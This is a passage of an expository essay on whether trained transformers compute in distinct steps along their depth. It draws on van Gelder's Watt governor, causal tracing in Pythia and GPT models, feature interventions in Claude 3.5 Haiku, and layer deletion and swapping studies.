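In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map's score was near-perfect from the start. Linear maps therefore look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. Geiger and colleagues also cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate, although they know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable this way.

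One could allow only maps to natural states, and so rule out arbitrary collections of states like Putnam's. Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude them.

Some philosophers say a system computes with its parts only if those parts already represent something. This requirement excludes many artificial maps, but it needs an account of representation that doesn't depend on which algorithm the system implements.

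**Generalization.** One can fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps failed when tested on names that were not used to fit them. Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalization. They accept that even a contorted map gives an implementation in a minimal sense, because it allows control over the system, but they deny that it makes a good explanation. In their view, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour if it helps to predict what the network will do in new cases, and not every map supports this.

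For residual networks, how the map τ changes with depth also matters. Suppose a network leaves the state (p, q) unchanged in every layer. If τ maps the state to p and q at the first layer and to p + q at the second, the commuting condition holds and the network appears to add, although the addition happens in τ. Using the same map at every layer, or one that changes only gradually, prevents this. Limiting how much the map can stretch distances would also help, because a flow can bring two states almost together, and a map that separates them again relies on a difference that later layers may be unable to use.

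### When a stepwise description adds nothing

The philosopher Tim van Gelder defended the opposing view in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. If θ is the angle of the arms and ω the engine's speed, then

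d²θ/dt² = (nω)²·cos θ·sin θ − (g/l)·sin θ − k·dθ/dt,

where n, g, l and k are constants. The terms describe the outward push of the rotation, the pull of gravity and friction.

A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction, adjusting the valve and starting again. Van Gelder argues that the governor does none of this. The speed and the arms affect each other at the same time, and there is no natural way to divide the motion into operations. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) contrasts the dynamical approach to cognition with the dominant view that cognitive agents are digital computers.

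The test supports his claim about the governor. The governor never finishes measuring before it begins to adjust, so there is no region that could mark the end of a step. The arm angle is not a reliable measurement of speed either. At a constant speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l·n²·ω²), but while the speed is changing, the same speed can occur with different angles. One could describe the governor every tenth of a second, but every twentieth would do just as well. Its equation already predicts the effect of holding the arms or opening the valve, and a list of steps would add nothing.

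However, the governor is a poor guide to other continuous systems. The voltages in a processor also obey coupled differential equations, yet a stepwise description lets us predict the result of a long calculation without solving them. Van Gelder's example therefore shows only that some continuous systems don't compute in steps. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks the debate relies too much on intuitions about simple systems like the governor, and suggests comparing cognition with analog computers such as the MONIAC, which computes with flowing water. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, argues that an account of cognition needs both dynamical and computational concepts, and that the important question is how structures that process information arise in dynamical systems.

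### Facts and choices

Whether a network's hidden states stay close to an ODE's solution is a question of fact. Whether a particular algorithm describes the network is also a factual question, once researchers agree on the map from the network's states to the algorithm's, the valid states and the interventions. They may disagree about which maps to allow, which is partly a choice that depends on what they want to explain. But they can test a map on new examples, where it will fail if it fits only the examples used to find it.

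When two descriptions both pass, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. An engineer uses voltages to find out why a chip overheats and bits to find out why a program crashes. Whole steps and half steps of the QR flow are another such pair. Likewise, it may be true both that a network is a flow and that it adds numbers in two steps. These descriptions conflict only if they predict different results, for example when someone changes the running total halfway through.

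## Do trained transformers show distinct computational steps along their depth?

When researchers replaced intermediate results inside trained transformers, the output sometimes changed as expected if the model computes in distinct steps. They have also deleted and reordered layers, usually with little loss of performance. These findings are compatible if the model works through a few phases in a definite order and each phase takes many layers.

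### Causal tracing

Causal tracing looks for the hidden states through which a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to study how models complete factual sentences. As *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes, the method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and researchers record the probability of the right answer.
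2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowers that probability.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean hidden state at one token position after one layer.

Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where restoring a single state is enough to recover the answer. From this map, Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers play a decisive role at the subject's last token. To check this, they rewrote facts by changing weights at various layers. The edits generalized best around the 18th of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. According to Liu and colleagues, later work by Meng's group showed that editing several layers together works better than editing one.

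In 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the tracing on six Pythia models with 6 to 36 layers, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Only the deepest, Pythia-12B, gave a usable signal, because the others assigned "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run.

The map for Pythia-12B shows two groups of layers. In the earlier group, restoring the state at any one of the three subject tokens recovered much of the probability. In the later group, restoring the state at "downtown" did so. Within each group, the recovered probability varied from layer to layer without a clear trend, which Liu and colleagues interpret as many layers doing the same job noisily. The groups cover roughly the same share of the depth as those in Meng and colleagues' maps for models with 28, 44 and 48 layers.

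Part of this pattern is unavoidable. At the start, only the subject tokens contain noise, so restoring "downtown" can't help. At the end, the model predicts from the last position alone, so restoring the subject no longer helps. Any model that answers the question must move the information from the subject to the last position, whether in one layer or twenty. The informative part is how abruptly the information moves.

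The breadth of the earlier group is also weak evidence that its layers share the work. If layer 10 alone looked up the fact, restoring a clean subject state at layer 3 would still work, because that state would then pass through layer 10. The unevenness within the groups is better evidence, but the other subject tokens stay noisy and can keep disturbing the restored position through attention. The result also comes from only one prompt and one draw of noise.

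### Replacing an intermediate fact

A more direct test for a step is to replace its result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this test to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could recall Texas and then the capital of Texas, or it could use a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

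Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for a language model's MLP blocks, built from 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is rarely active and often responds to a recognizable concept. They then traced how these features influenced one another on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" directly.

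The substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly, so they tested the graph by intervening in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

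A true stepwise description has to hold up under this kind of intervention. Lindsey and colleagues also grouped and labelled the features before measuring the effects, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a contorted map. But some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger push, so the second step does not work equally well with every substitute. The examples are also favorably selected, since the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

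Other models show related structure. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) traces a longer chain in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, from the query to the relevant rule, then to the facts and the decision. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) identifies attention heads that pass on the intermediate fact, or bridge, in multilingual two-hop questions. Replacing these heads' output with its average raised the loss by 0.84 to 2.07, which lowered the typical probability of the right answer by a factor of 2.3 to 7.9.

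None of these results requires one layer per step. The Texas features could build up gradually over many layers, and the adding flow in the previous section would pass the same test.

### Order by layer or by dependence

A model may start computing "Austin" before it has finished computing "Texas", even though "Austin" depends on "Texas". *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded entities from the hidden states of models answering multi-hop questions. The final answer, read at the prompt's last token, often became decodable at the same layer as the bridge entities, read at the subject token, or at an earlier one. These inversions became more common as the number of hops increased. They contradict the idea that each hop has its own block of layers and ends before the next begins.

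The inversion could occur whether or not the answer depends on the bridge. Suppose that the signal for the bridge grows as m = s, and that the signal for the answer follows dy/ds = 5m, so y = 2.5s². If decoding requires a signal of 0.9, the answer can be decoded at s = 0.6 and the bridge only at s = 0.9, even though the answer is computed entirely from the bridge. Changing m would still change y, but there is no depth-time at which the first step ends and the second begins. A memorized shortcut that bypasses the bridge could also produce an inversion.

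Layers do impose some order, however. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites two ways of repairing failed two-hop answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the representation from the first hop into a prompt for the second, and Yu and colleagues let lower layers attend to higher ones. Both repairs make sense if the bridge sometimes appears only after the layers that could have used it. An ODE can have the same problem if F changes with depth-time, because a lookup that is possible at s = 0.4 may be impossible at s = 0.8. Looped models, such as the Ouro models in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, run the same layers several times, so a bridge that appears late in one pass can be used in the next.

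Sometimes the second step is missing. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studies models that learn to go from a to b and from b to c but fail on unfamiliar combinations of the two. The training task does not require the model to treat b as the same thing when it is an output and when it is an input. Adding trivial examples that map b to itself restored two-hop reasoning.

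*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaced the hidden state of a bridge entity at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different context. It attributes two-hop generalization to the gradual alignment of such states during training. A stepwise description requires this alignment, because two states that both represent "Texas" must lead to the same capital. A network can store the facts for both hops without meeting this requirement.

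### Deleting and swapping layers

If every layer performed its own operation, removing or reordering layers should usually break the computation. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, either skipping one layer or running two neighbouring layers in reverse order, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their top predictions. Swapping neighbours in the middle did less harm than deleting a layer, but removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. In an earlier deletion test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial.

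Small updates explain why swaps do so little. Let two neighbouring layers have updates f and g with Jacobians J_f and J_g. Running f first gives approximately

h + f(h) + g(h) + J_g·f(h),

because g acts on a state that f has already moved. In the reverse order, the last term is J_f·g(h). The swap therefore changes the result by J_g·f − J_f·g, while deleting g removes g itself. If the updates and Jacobians are of order 1/L, the swap costs only 1/L² and the deletion 1/L. With large updates, this advantage disappears. The table starts from h = 1.

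| Two layers | Normal order | Swapped | Second layer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.1, then add 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.21 | 1.1 |
| Multiply by 2, then add 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The first and last layers resemble the second row. Liu and colleagues found that in Pythia these layers turn the hidden state by nearly 90°. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the initial vector for each token. If the second layer runs before the first, it receives raw embeddings, which it never received in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

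A transformer that still works after its layers are swapped does not necessarily follow a continuous flow, because updates of any size commute if they neither read nor change the same coordinates. Tolerating layer deletion does not establish a flow either.

A model can depend on the order of its early and late layers even if swapping any two neighbouring layers has little effect. Reversing a stack of L layers takes L(L − 1)/2 swaps of neighbours, which is 276 swaps for 24 layers. If each swap shifts the final state by 1/24² in the same direction, the total shift is 0.48, about half the distance the state travels if its updates are all of size 1/24 and aligned.

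An average over ordinary text also hides rare cases. Between 5% and 28% of the top predictions changed, and those may be the ones that needed a particular layer. Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies all found models generally robust to skipping and reordering layers, except on mathematics.

### Stages of inference

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, on five model families, into a hypothesis of four stages.

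| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention in early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out features such as a word's meaning in context | A linear classifier identifies word senses best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
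| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that would add noise | Neurons that suppress particular tokens are most common in the last layers |

There is good evidence that the steps occur in an order, but weaker evidence of boundaries between them. When Lad and colleagues applied the model's output layer to intermediate hidden states, the uncertainty of the resulting predictions stayed high until about the middle of the network and then fell steadily. The share of neurons that promote tokens also changed gradually, rising to a peak about 85% of the way through. These trends look more like a rule that changes with depth-time than like one operation ending and another starting.

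Lad and colleagues also found blocks of layers with similar hidden states. Gahtan and colleagues showed that adding up unrelated updates is enough to make neighbouring states similar, so similarity within a block is weak evidence of a distinct computational step. The edges of the blocks are more informative, because accumulation alone makes similarity fall off gradually. But an edge could come from a few tokens whose states suddenly become very long. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found a 310-fold peak in the length of the first token's state at layer 2.

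The stages are not yet a strictly stepwise description. They come from averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues do not replace what one stage passes to the next, whereas Lindsey and colleagues made such a replacement with Texas.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solved a problem by performing its steps in successive layers, it should use deeper layers for longer problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on the computation at later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the first half affected later tokens, but skipping most of the layers in the second half had almost no effect on them. The second half was still important for predicting the current token, so it seems mainly to refine that prediction.

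To compare problems of different difficulty, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

A flat average can hide additional steps, because the score is 30 whether layers 20 and 40 matter equally or layers 10, 30 and 50 do. A second experiment by Csordás and colleagues avoids this problem. They replaced one token's hidden state after a given layer with an uninformative average, which shows how deep into the model that token is still needed. In an arithmetic example, every number mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the numbers for later operations were not needed at deeper layers than the rest. The result for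 a two-hop question was less clear.

*Layer-Order Inversion* provides similar evidence, since answers that require more hops did not emerge later in the network. Liu and colleagues also list Gupta and colleagues (2025) and Hu and colleagues (2025) among the studies that find many layers redundant or their changes incremental.

This conflicts less with the Dallas result than it seems to. Two dependent lookups can fit into the first half of a model, and a model could use those same layers for easy and hard questions. If a question needs more lookups than fit, the model may rely on a shortcut or answer incorrectly, and then the depth score stays flat because the extra steps never happen. A model that writes out its reasoning can also spread the steps over many tokens, so a harder problem lengthens the text without deepening the computation for each token.

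Transformers do not seem inherently limited to a fixed use of depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million weights from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used more layers. The effect was stronger in a model that shares weights between layers, especially when it was not trained to predict the question. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model did not produce this effect on most examples.

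### A few phases, many layers

If layers form groups that grow as a model gets deeper, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the same computation can be described at two levels. The coarse description is a sequence of phases in which the model assembles words and names, retrieves related facts, and then chooses the next token. At the finer level, the computation consists of many small updates that follow a mean ODE. The tracing maps with similar proportions and the match between layers at equal relative depth in small and large Qwen models support this, but both comparisons are indirect.

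Some findings fit this picture less well. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of later layers and found that a few pairs of layers interact strongly, including some that are far apart. Induction heads depend on an earlier layer in this way, because it prepares their input. If a deeper model still relies on one particular layer for such an operation, and that layer's update does not shrink as depth grows, the hidden state jumps at that layer and has no continuous limit.

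Comparing models of equal width and different depths could settle whether trained transformers compute in distinct steps. Researchers would pick a task with a known intermediate result and delete middle layers one at a time. If the task still depended on a single layer in models with 24, 48 and 96 layers, the continuous description would fail for that task, even if the models tolerated the deletions on average text. Causal tracing gives a similar test by showing how many layers a transfer of information takes. The transfer is a discrete step if it takes one or two layers whatever the model's depth, but not if it always takes a tenth of the layers.

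The coarse description, too, would be wrong if swapping layers from different phases did no more damage than swapping layers equally far apart within one phase, or if replacing an intermediate fact changed the answer correctly only on the prompts researchers had used to find the features. If deeper models kept adding new phases instead of lengthening the old ones, the number of steps would grow with depth, and the layers would have no common path to sample more finely.
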